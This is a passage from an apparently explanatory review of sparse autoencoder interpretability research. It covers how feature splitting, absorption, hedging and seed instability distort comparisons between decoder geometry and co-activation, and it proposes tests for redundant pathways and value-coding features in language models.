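Feature splitting also produces features with similar vectors that fire on different inputs, as with the two "topology" features, but it leaves no arbitrary gaps in their firing. In an SAE for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, one feature responds to tokens that start with "l" and another to tokens that start with "L". Both align with the direction for the letter L, but no token starts with both. If each decoder vector is the sum of the shared direction and a separate part of equal length, and all three components are perpendicular to one another,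 the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5.

To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier for each letter on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an added feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. A researcher can test a suspected mismatch in a similar way, by combining the firing records of the two features and checking whether the result matches a single feature in a narrower SAE. If it does, the mismatch reflects how finely the dictionary divides one concept.

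Finding a feature's nearest vector in a narrower SAE is not enough on its own to identify feature splitting. In the SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on astrophysics abstracts, a general feature for periodicity appeared at all three sizes, and the largest SAE added a narrower one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, which looks like ordinary splitting. But two other features in the largest SAE, for Lyman Break Galaxies (LBG) and Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi (LTB) models, had a feature for Luminous Blue Variables (LBV) as their nearest match. The three have little in common except their similar abbreviations.

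### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption and splitting need a dictionary with enough entries to represent the specific concepts. A dictionary with too few entries can make decoder vectors agree with firing patterns even if the model's own directions don't. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated the underlying effect using an SAE with one entry and inputs built from two perpendicular ground-truth features.

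When the two ground-truth features fired independently, the entry learned only the more common feature's direction. When the less common feature fired only alongside the more common one, the entry also contained some of the less common feature's direction, at about a quarter of the weight. When the less common feature tended to fire without the other, the entry contained a negative amount of its direction.

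The size of this mixture follows from the covariances. The first ground-truth feature is present on 25% of inputs and the second on a fifth of those, so their covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1875 & 0.0375 \\ 0.0375 & 0.0475 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the entry uses the same vector to encode and decode, the direction that minimizes reconstruction error is the first principal component of this matrix. This component contains 0.25 times as much of the second direction as of the first. Mixing the two directions lowers the error from 0.0475 to 0.0381, but the entry no longer represents either concept exactly. The section on interference covers a model that compresses two correlated features into one dimension, and here the SAE does the same.

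Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help when one ground-truth feature always implies the other, because mixing their directions doesn't make the entry fire more often. Raising it did help in an experiment where the two features were only loosely correlated. SAEs with an entry for each ground-truth feature recovered both directions despite the correlation.

Agreement between the two structures can arise when only some features have dictionary entries. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions each have an entry, and both tend to occur with a third concept that has none. If each entry includes the third concept's direction at a quarter of the weight of its own, the cosine between the two entries rises from 0 to 0.06. With 16 such missing concepts, it rises to 0.5. Concepts that occur with the same others often occur together too, so these cosines would tend to follow the firing patterns.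 This extrapolates from the toy experiment, and it is unclear how much of the agreement in real dictionaries it explains.

Hedging occurs in real dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, added 64 new features to each, and continued training. They measured how far the existing decoder vectors moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The remaining movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still above zero in the widest. In one case study, they added a single feature, which responded to CSS files linked in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which is used mainly to link such files.

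Li and colleagues studied the same layer with about 16,000 features, so hedging could explain some of the agreement they found. Repeating their comparison at several widths would not show whether it does, because splitting also changes with width. A better test would add features to one SAE and check whether cosines between the old features fall while their firing patterns stay about the same.

Hedging occurs in narrow dictionaries and absorption in wide ones, so no width avoids both problems. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first few features to reconstruct the hidden state by themselves, reduce absorption but increase hedging for those features.

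### Composed features

An SAE can also add an entry for a combination of concepts that the model represents separately. In an example that the hedging paper credits to an earlier post by Till, an SAE with features for "red" and "triangle" learns a third for "red triangle". Unlike absorption, this doesn't require a hierarchy between the concepts, since red things are often not triangles.

Suppose each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, with perpendicular directions and every combination equally common. A faithful dictionary has six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two on each input. A composed dictionary has nine, one for each combination, and uses one on each input, which reduces the total activation from 2 to 1.41. In the composed dictionary, "red triangle" has a cosine of 0.5 with "red square" and 0 with "blue square". But no two features ever fire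 together, and phi is −0.125 for every pair, so only the decoder vectors show which combinations share a colour or a shape.

With 100 colours and 100 shapes, an SAE would need 10,000 features to give each combination its own feature, instead of 200 to represent colours and shapes separately, so SAEs probably compose only common combinations. As some evidence of this, Chanin and colleagues report that Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first, and that the second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

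Composition can also hide the pairs that BluelightAI asked about. If a model's two ways of detecting French nearly always agree, the SAE can lower its penalty by merging them into one feature. Finding no such pair in a dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the model has one way of detecting French.

### Why firing depends on the encoder

The formula for a feature's activation contains its encoder vector and a bias, but not its decoder vector. Replacing every decoder vector in a trained SAE with a random one would make the reconstructions useless, but every feature would still fire on the same tokens. Decoder vectors and firing patterns are related only because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together.

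A Top-K SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores on each token, so whether a feature fires also depends on the encoder vectors of the other features, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in quite different directions. In an SAE for computer-science abstracts, O'Neill and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.57 between the two, even though the vectors were parallel when training began. The cosine tended to be lower for features whose decoder vectors had a close neighbour, probably because an encoder vector has to respond to its own feature but not to similar ones.

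In the two-feature example from the beginning, suppose the two decoder vectors have a cosine of $\rho$, and the encoder vectors lie in the same plane and recover both activations exactly. Each encoder vector then has a cosine of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with its own decoder vector, which is 0.6 for $\rho = 0.8$. A single neighbour with a cosine of 0.82 would produce the average encoder-decoder cosine that O'Neill and colleagues measured, but so would many weaker overlaps. The tendency they found was slight, so the nearest neighbour explains only a small part of the variation.

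In the same two-feature case, the two encoder vectors have a cosine of $-\rho$. The absorbing features at the start of this section, for example, have decoder vectors with a cosine of +0.71 and encoder vectors with a cosine of −0.71. In the toy hedging experiment, by contrast, the SAE mixed the extra direction into the encoder and decoder about equally. Comparing encoder cosines with decoder cosines can therefore help to distinguish absorption from hedging. A reversed sign doesn't prove absorption, though, because any pair of overlapping features with an exact encoder has one.

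### Retraining with a different seed

The simplest control is to retrain the SAE on the same data with different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

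Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable, so even an interpretable feature may be missing from another SAE. SAEs shared fewer features when they had wider dictionaries or more active features, and shared more when they were trained longer.

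A researcher can retest a mismatch only if both of its features reappear. If features reappeared independently, both would do so for 18% of pairs in the Pythia SAEs and 9% in the Llama SAEs. The true figures could be higher, because related features may well reappear or disappear together.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappeared more often than in the earlier results. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared in almost all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The smaller dictionaries and different model may explain much of the difference from the earlier results.

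The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments. Switching off a set of them changed the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable features. A mismatch between two stable features is therefore more likely to involve something the model uses.

The individual unstable vectors didn't reappear, but the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that autoencoders trained from different seeds divide the same subspace along different directions, just as a plane can be described with many pairs of axes. The cosine between two unstable features would then be partly arbitrary. However, the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% that of the full space. A random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in such a subspace, so knowing the subspace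 does little to narrow down where any particular feature should lie.

Both studies match features by their vectors, so they show which parts of a dictionary recur. They don't test whether the agreement between vectors and firing patterns also recurs. That overall agreement could be stable even if individual features are not. Computing it separately for each of the 96 SAEs would test whether it is stable, without matching any features.

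Similar performance can't replace such a check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines feature reproducibility and concludes that SAEs can behave alike without learning the same features.

### SAEs trained on random models

Another control is to train SAEs on an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description identified the tokens on which the feature fired.

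In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. To check the scoring, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The random models had no abstract features. Their features responded to only one or a few tokens even in later layers, while later-layer features in trained models responded to a wider range. So a dictionary full of features with accurate descriptions can come from a model that computes nothing useful.

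These measures concern individual features and reconstructions, but the same random models would also be a good baseline for comparing the two structures. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would still fire in many of the same 256-token blocks, because this depends on the text. With random word vectors, the two features' decoder vectors would probably not be very similar, although even untrained attention mixes nearby tokens and might create some similarity. In the version that keeps the trained word vectors, related words would start out with similar vectors. Comparing how well the two structures agree in the trained model and in these two versions would show how much of the agreement comes from the text, the word vectors and the later layers.

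### Changing the architecture

The rule for choosing active features can affect the structure of both the feature directions and the firing patterns. In the extreme case of a Top-K SAE with $k = 1$, no two features ever fire together, whatever the model represents. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, Top-K SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than ReLU SAEs.

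Matching-pursuit SAEs connect firing to decoder vectors more directly. They select the feature whose vector has the largest dot product with the hidden state, subtract its contribution, and repeat on the remainder. For example, with the earlier vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, the hidden state $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$ is $(1.4, 0.3)$. The first step selects $d_1$ with an activation of 1.4 and leaves $(0, 0.3)$. The second step gives $d_2$ an activation of only 0.18, whereas the exact encoder from the earlier example would give 1 and 0.5. Because subtraction removes most of what similar vectors share, features with similar vectors tend to be less likely to fire together.

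Of the three controls, architecture has the most direct evidence on how the structures relate, because Costa and Tolooshams compared four SAE designs. The design affected the cosines between features that often fire together, so a perpendicular pair that fires together in only one design is weak evidence about the model.

### Checks for a reported mismatch

Besides varying the window, threshold and minimum count, a researcher who finds a mismatch can run these checks, roughly in order of cost:

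1. Look for absorption. Train a linear classifier to detect the more general concept in the hidden states, and find tokens where it succeeds but the general feature is silent. If the other feature fires there, remove the general direction from its decoder vector and test whether switching it off still has the same effect on the model.
2. Compare dictionaries of different widths for the same layer. A pair that becomes a single feature in a narrower dictionary is probably a split. A cosine that shrinks when the SAE gains new features suggests hedging.
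3. Retrain with several seeds. Report how often both features reappear and, when they do, how much their cosine and phi vary. If they rarely reappear, compare the subspaces of larger groups of features instead.
4. Repeat the comparison with another architecture, preferably one with a different rule for choosing active features.
5. For a claim about a whole dictionary, run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model, using the same text. Mismatches that are equally common there don't depend on what the model learned.
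6. Measure the directions without an SAE. In the opening example, the average hidden state for tokens with only the general concept, minus the average for tokens with neither, is $g$. The average for tokens with both, minus the average for tokens with only the general concept, is $s$. These differences are perpendicular whichever dictionary the SAE has learned. The method needs labelled text, and it needs enough tokens where one concept varies while the other stays fixed.

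## What a mismatch can show about the model's computation

A mismatch that passes these checks can still have several causes. Suppose the two features for French text in the earlier example, one responding to spelling and the other to common words, fire together but have perpendicular decoder vectors. BluelightAI would suggest separate pathways as the cause. A pathway is a chain of components, each either an attention head (which copies information from one token to another) or a feed-forward layer (which processes each token separately). The vectors and firing records are consistent with this explanation, but also with at least three others.

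### Four explanations for features that fire together

Two features may fire together because they respond to properties of text that often occur together, as recipes and quantities do. The features still carry different information, and the toy networks described earlier gave such features perpendicular directions when the networks had enough dimensions.

A model may also store one concept in two roles. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum can't represent relationships. A vector for a duck plus a vector for a capybara gives the same hidden state whichever animal is sitting on the other. One way around this is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them:

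$$r = Ax + By$$

Each concept $v$ then has two directions, $Av$ for one role and $Bv$ for the other. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, these directions are nearly perpendicular, and an SAE would probably learn a separate feature for each one. Wattenberg and Viégas call such features "echoes".

An attention head could produce echoes by copying information from the previous token. If $t_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ before the head acts, the hidden state afterwards is

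$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Toxic language would then have the direction $v$ on the toxic token and $Av$ on the token after it. In Wattenberg and Viégas's idealised example, the contents of the two roles are independent, so a feature and its echo fire together only by chance. Real text is more repetitive. For example, if toxic tokens make up 1% of a corpus and come in runs of five, the phi coefficient between the feature and its echo is 0.80. Shifting the echo's firing record back by one token raises the coefficient to 1, and would be a simple way to look for echoes of this kind.

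The remaining possibility is that a model computes something once and writes it in two directions, so that later components can use it separately. One group might use "this text is French" to choose the next word, and another to choose punctuation. The model could then turn down the punctuation direction without affecting the other, for instance in a French quotation that follows English punctuation rules.

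The four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Components that write the features | After switching off the writers of one feature | Effects on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways | Different | The other still fires | Similar |
| Two properties of the same text | Usually different | The other usually still fires | Different |
| One concept in two roles | An attention head writes the copy | Without the head, the copy disappears and the original remains | May differ |
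| One result for two uses | The same | Both weaken | Different |

These are only tendencies. All pathways start from the same text, so two sets of components are only separate to a degree. A single attention head can also write many unrelated things, so a shared writer doesn't prove that two features carry the same result. The combination of different writers and similar effects distinguishes separate pathways.

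It may seem simpler to remove one feature from the hidden state and check whether the other still fires. But both features describe the same hidden state, so neither can influence the other at that layer. If a researcher removes feature $i$ and runs the encoder again, the input to feature $j$ changes by

$$-f_i(x)\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

where $e_j$ is the encoder vector of feature $j$. This number depends on the SAE's weights and on how strongly feature $i$ was firing. It contains no information about how the model computed either feature, so the researcher has to intervene on earlier components instead.

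Another sign of echoes would be a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one and would count it as strong evidence. The researcher would need to test the transformation on pairs that weren't used to find it. Hidden states in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so some matrix will map any 768 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any 768 targets, and a perfect fit to that many pairs isn't evidence of echoes. The previous-token features that Hansen found in GPT-2 small would be good ones to test, especially if one attention head writes them all.

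Without such a test, echoes are easy to mistake for two unrelated properties, because they may affect the output differently. For example, the current word's toxicity might influence the next word more than the previous word's toxicity does, even if both predict toxic text equally well. Wattenberg and Viégas think this could help explain why the best direction for detecting a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. They call their arguments conjectural, and it is still unclear how common echoes are in real models.

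### Comparing features by their effects

Separate pathways should have similar effects on the output, so testing for them requires a way to measure a feature's effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced one called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). It starts from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of a hidden state, removes one active feature, and runs the rest of the model on both versions. The effect of feature $j$ in context $c$ is

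$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c\big(\hat{x} - f_j(x)\, d_j\big) - \phi_c(\hat{x})$$

where $\phi_c$ gives the logits, the scores that the model assigns to every possible next token. Both versions contain the same reconstruction error, so the difference between them comes only from the feature.

Removing a feature always changes the hidden state along the same line, that of $d_j$. The change in the logits can still vary, because later layers treat the same change differently in different contexts. To measure this variation, Hoang and colleagues took a feature's effects in $n$ contexts and averaged the cosines between them:

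$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\big(\Delta_j^{(a)}, \Delta_j^{(b)}\big)$$

A feature that changes the logits in the same direction every time scores 1. A low score is harder to interpret. If a feature pushes the logits one way in four contexts and exactly the opposite way in four others, it scores −0.14, even though all its effects lie on one line. FEGA therefore also tests whether the effects lie on a line, form several clusters of directions, or lie in a subspace of a few dimensions.

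Hoang and colleagues applied the method to SAEs of three designs, each with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They studied two groups of features, factual and lookup. For the factual group, they searched for features they could use to change the country the model names for a city without changing other facts, such as the city's language. For the lookup group, they used four tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt, such as copying the word that came after an earlier sequence. They included every feature that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples and did so consistently across different prompts.

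This table pools the results for the three SAEs. It leaves out 8,750 factual features with too few usable contexts and counts a lookup feature once for each task it was selected for.

| Shape of the effects | Lookup features | Factual features |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 25 |
| Another simple shape | 3 | 2,058 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No shape assigned | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

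Almost no features in either group had a single direction of effect. Factual features had simple shapes more often, but those shapes usually involved several directions. Removing nine lookup features from one SAE still cut accuracy on a classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The variation in direction makes sense for features that help with copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different logits.

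These results show that a feature's decoder vector alone is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output, because the vector is fixed while the effect changes across contexts. They don't establish whether effects follow either the decoder structure or the co-activation structure. Hoang and colleagues compared each feature with itself across contexts, and did not test whether features with similar vectors, or features that fire together, have similar effects.

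Their lookup features would be a good starting point for the missing comparison. Each fires on at least 90% of a task's examples, so any two from the same task fire together on at least 80% of them. A researcher could test whether the pairs with the most similar decoder vectors also have the most similar effects.

The findings come from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature, and more than half of the features in the table received no label. A feature could also cause the same simple change one layer after the SAE in every context, and that change might spread out only as it passes through the remaining layers. Hoang and colleagues suggest checking this by repeating the analysis layer by layer.

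### A proposed test for separate pathways

The following experiment would distinguish the four explanations. It is a proposal, not a description of a published study.

1. **Choose the pairs.** Select features with a single-token phi above 0.5 and a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, and keep only pairs that reappear when the SAE is retrained. For each pair, choose a control pair that fires about as often and as strongly but meets only by chance.
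2. **Find the writers.** A transformer's hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs $o_c$ of all earlier components. The input to feature $i$ is therefore $\sum_c e_i \cdot o_c$ plus a constant, which gives each component's exact contribution. Compare the lists of contributions for the two features.
3. **Switch off the writers.** Replace the outputs of the main components behind one feature with their averages over other text, and measure how much the other feature weakens.
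4. **Compare the effects.** On tokens where both features fire, remove each one separately and then both together. Compute the cosine between the two separate effects on each token before averaging, because FEGA shows that effects can change from one context to the next.
5. **Edit the text.** Write passages in which only one of the two cues is present, such as French with the common words deleted or recipes without quantities.

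The joint removal in step 4 tests whether one feature can stand in for the other. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect of removing both, the interaction is

$$D_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - (\Delta_i + \Delta_j)$$

Suppose removing the spelling feature lowers the model's preference for a French next word by 0.2, removing the common-word feature lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. If the effects added up, removing both would lower it by only 0.5. The much larger drop suggests that the later layers need only one of the two features to keep most of the preference, as we would expect from redundant pathways.

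A small interaction would not rule out separate pathways, since later layers might just add the two signals. A large one would not be conclusive either, because transformers rescale their hidden states between layers, which can create interactions between unrelated features. The control pairs would show how large such interactions usually are.

The best evidence for separate pathways would be a pair of features with different writers and similar effects, where the model still continues in French after an edit silences either one. If silencing one feature changes only the punctuation, the two probably have different uses. In the recipe case, the model should still treat the text as a recipe after an edit silences the quantity feature, which would show that the features carry different information.

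### Features that mark presence and features that hold values

The opposite mismatch, similar vectors without co-activation, can also be informative. It often comes from tiling or from the SAE, but Prieto and colleagues describe a case where it reflects what a network computes. They distinguish two kinds of feature:

- A **presence-coding** feature marks whether something is there, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A linear classifier can recover the yes-or-no answer from the hidden state. Nothing about this kind of feature requires "Monday" to be near "Tuesday", so any such arrangement has to come from elsewhere, such as correlations in the text.
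- A **value-coding** feature holds a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. For some direction $w$ and constant $b$, the sum $w \cdot h(x) + b$ is close to that number. Two such features can hold the cosine and sine of an angle, and plotting them against each other gives a circle even if the inputs never occur together.

Scaling also affects the two kinds of feature differently. Doubling the value of a presence-coding feature for "January" should just represent January more strongly. Doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.87 gives 1.74, which is too large to be a cosine.

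Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks to show that value-coding features can produce shapes without correlations. In the map task, a network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to output which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. In the addition task, a network added two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two cities or numbers occurred together more often than any others.

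Both networks learned ordered shapes anyway. A linear probe trained to read coordinates from some cities' vectors predicted the other cities' coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.98. In the addition task, the numbers' vectors formed circles. Coordinates are useful for the map task because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction between them.

The researchers then tested whether the networks used these values. They kept only the subspace that held the values, or removed only that subspace.

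| | Map accuracy | Map loss | Addition accuracy | Addition loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.9% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.0001 |
| Value subspace only | 93.2% | 0.29 | 94.0% | 0.16 |
| Everything else | 22.4% | 6.39 | 3.1% | 11.75 |

The second row is the stronger evidence. The low accuracies in the last row are less surprising, because removing part of a vector can damage a network merely by giving the next layer unusual inputs. In the second row, accuracy stayed above 93% after the network lost more than 90% of its embedding dimensions, which is much harder to explain unless the remaining dimensions held most of the information needed for the task. The higher losses in that row suggest that the removed dimensions still contributed something.

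### What co-activation can and can't rule out

Prieto and colleagues propose a test based on this distinction. When a group of features forms a recognisable shape, the test is whether the shape reflects how the features fire together. The month circle in their word-list networks reflects joint firing, which points to presence-coding features. In the map network, nearby cities have similar vectors without occurring together, which points to value-coding features.

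The test is harder to apply to an SAE trained on a language model. Features that tile a circle seldom fire on the same token, whatever the circle's origin, so their single-token phi would be low and the test would misclassify a circle that came from text statistics. Measuring co-activation over longer windows may not fix this, since Karkada and colleagues recovered the month circle without any co-occurrences between months. A fair test would have to compare whole rows of the co-activation matrix.

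Vectors can also be similar for a reason that doesn't appear in either kind of count. Seattle and Tacoma lie in almost the same direction from most other cities, so a network that predicts directions can treat them alike. Similarly, a language model might give two words similar vectors because similar text tends to follow them. The similarity would reflect how the model uses the words, but it wouldn't show that the model stores a numerical value for each.

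Even if a shape matches the co-activation structure, the model may use it to hold values. The circle of months is the clearest example, since correlations in text are enough to produce it and language models also seem to calculate with it. Prieto and colleagues raise the possibility that presence-coding features have value-coding components, for example when the vector for a city includes its coordinates. Their test is therefore better at showing where a shape came from than how the model uses it.

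### Curves that language models use

To find out what a model does with a shape, researchers have to change the shape inside the model. Engels and colleagues did this with the circles that represent days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using modular arithmetic problems such as finding the day two days after Saturday. They conclude from these interventions that the models use the circles to solve the problems, and that each circle works as a single unit. As far as they know, no one had previously shown that a circular representation of a concept has a causal role in a language model.

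In the weekday mismatch, the Monday and Thursday features seldom fire together because they stand for different values of one variable, the day of the week, but their vectors lie on a common circle that the model uses to calculate with that variable. A researcher who treated each feature as a separate concept would miss this connection.

The interventions don't by themselves show how the model calculates the answer. If the days were evenly spaced, a model could add two days by rotating the circle about 103 degrees, but it could also get the same answer in other ways. Engels and colleagues note that small networks trained on modular addition use circles in at least two different algorithms, "clock" and "pizza". They also report that the weekday circle in Mistral 7B represents time as continuous. This seems to conflict with the empty gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between weekdays in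 Llama-3.1-8B, though the models differ.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) describes more of the steps in a computation. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the length of the current line. The researchers found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position on a curve. Families of features tile the curve, like place cells. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, one of the steps that lead to accurate predictions.

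A simplified example shows how a twist could help. Suppose character counts lie on a circle, with each count 3 degrees past the previous one, and line widths lie on a second circle in the same way. The dot product between the two positions is highest when the count equals the width. Rotating the count circle forward by 15 degrees moves this peak to five characters before the end of the line, when the model has to determine whether the next word will fit.

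This calculation depends on the arrangement of the vectors. If the count features had random directions but the same firing patterns, a single rotation would no longer shift every count by five characters. Features for 20 and 60 characters never fire on the same token, and their firing records alone wouldn't show that one operation acts on both. Mendel argued that a list of features leaves out this kind of information.

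Other groups have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE features that fire most strongly at one position in the line and less on either side. Automatic descriptions of these features often omitted their role in counting, because the descriptions summarise the text on which a feature fires. But HarmlessAI's partial reproduction, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), reports that its results contradict part of Anthropic's account, so other models may represent line length differently.

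### Structure that belongs to the data

Some interpretability researchers object to explaining a model by finding structure in its hidden states. Hidden states are computed from text, which has many regularities that the model may never use. Standard SAE training does not depend on what later layers do with a hidden state, so both the decoder structure and the co-activation structure might describe the data more than the model.

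Suppose a network is trained to add two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ happens to equal $x^2$ throughout its training data. Its hidden states then lie on a parabola, and an SAE might tile the parabola with features that have similar vectors but fire on different inputs. The network could still be adding $x$ and $y$ without using the parabola. A researcher could test this by setting $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, a point that isn't on the curve. A network that adds its inputs would output 4, while one that had learned to compute $x + x^2$ from $x$ alone would output 2.

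Something similar happens in real models. Engels and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues, who found that the hidden states for numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shape, but that the shape had no causal role. The month circle in the word-list networks is another example. It helped compress the lists, but those networks never had to calculate which month comes next. A language model might contain the same circle for the same reason, so the interventions by Engels and colleagues are important for testing whether the model uses it.

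The most direct reply from defenders of the approach is that researchers can check a candidate structure by intervening on it, as in the experiments on days and months. This works when they already have a candidate, but it doesn't help them find the units that a model uses. How much the check shows also depends on the intervention. Removing a direction may harm a model's performance only because later layers have never received such a hidden state. Replacing one valid value with another is a stricter test, because it should produce a particular new answer. For example, changing Saturday to Sunday in the problem above should change the answer from Monday to Tuesday.

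Another reply is that people can learn from a description even if it divides things up differently from the model. Knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" is useful whether or not it handles "red square" as one unit. Critics answer that the same defence would apply to the raw entries of a hidden state, which also contain everything the model represents but which nobody considers an adequate explanation.

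Researchers could also build information about later layers into the dictionary. Some train SAEs to preserve the model's final output, and others train transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. These methods only partly help. If a layer only rotated the parabola, a transcoder could still tile the curve with features and predict the rotated points correctly, even though the network never used the relationship between $x$ and $y$.
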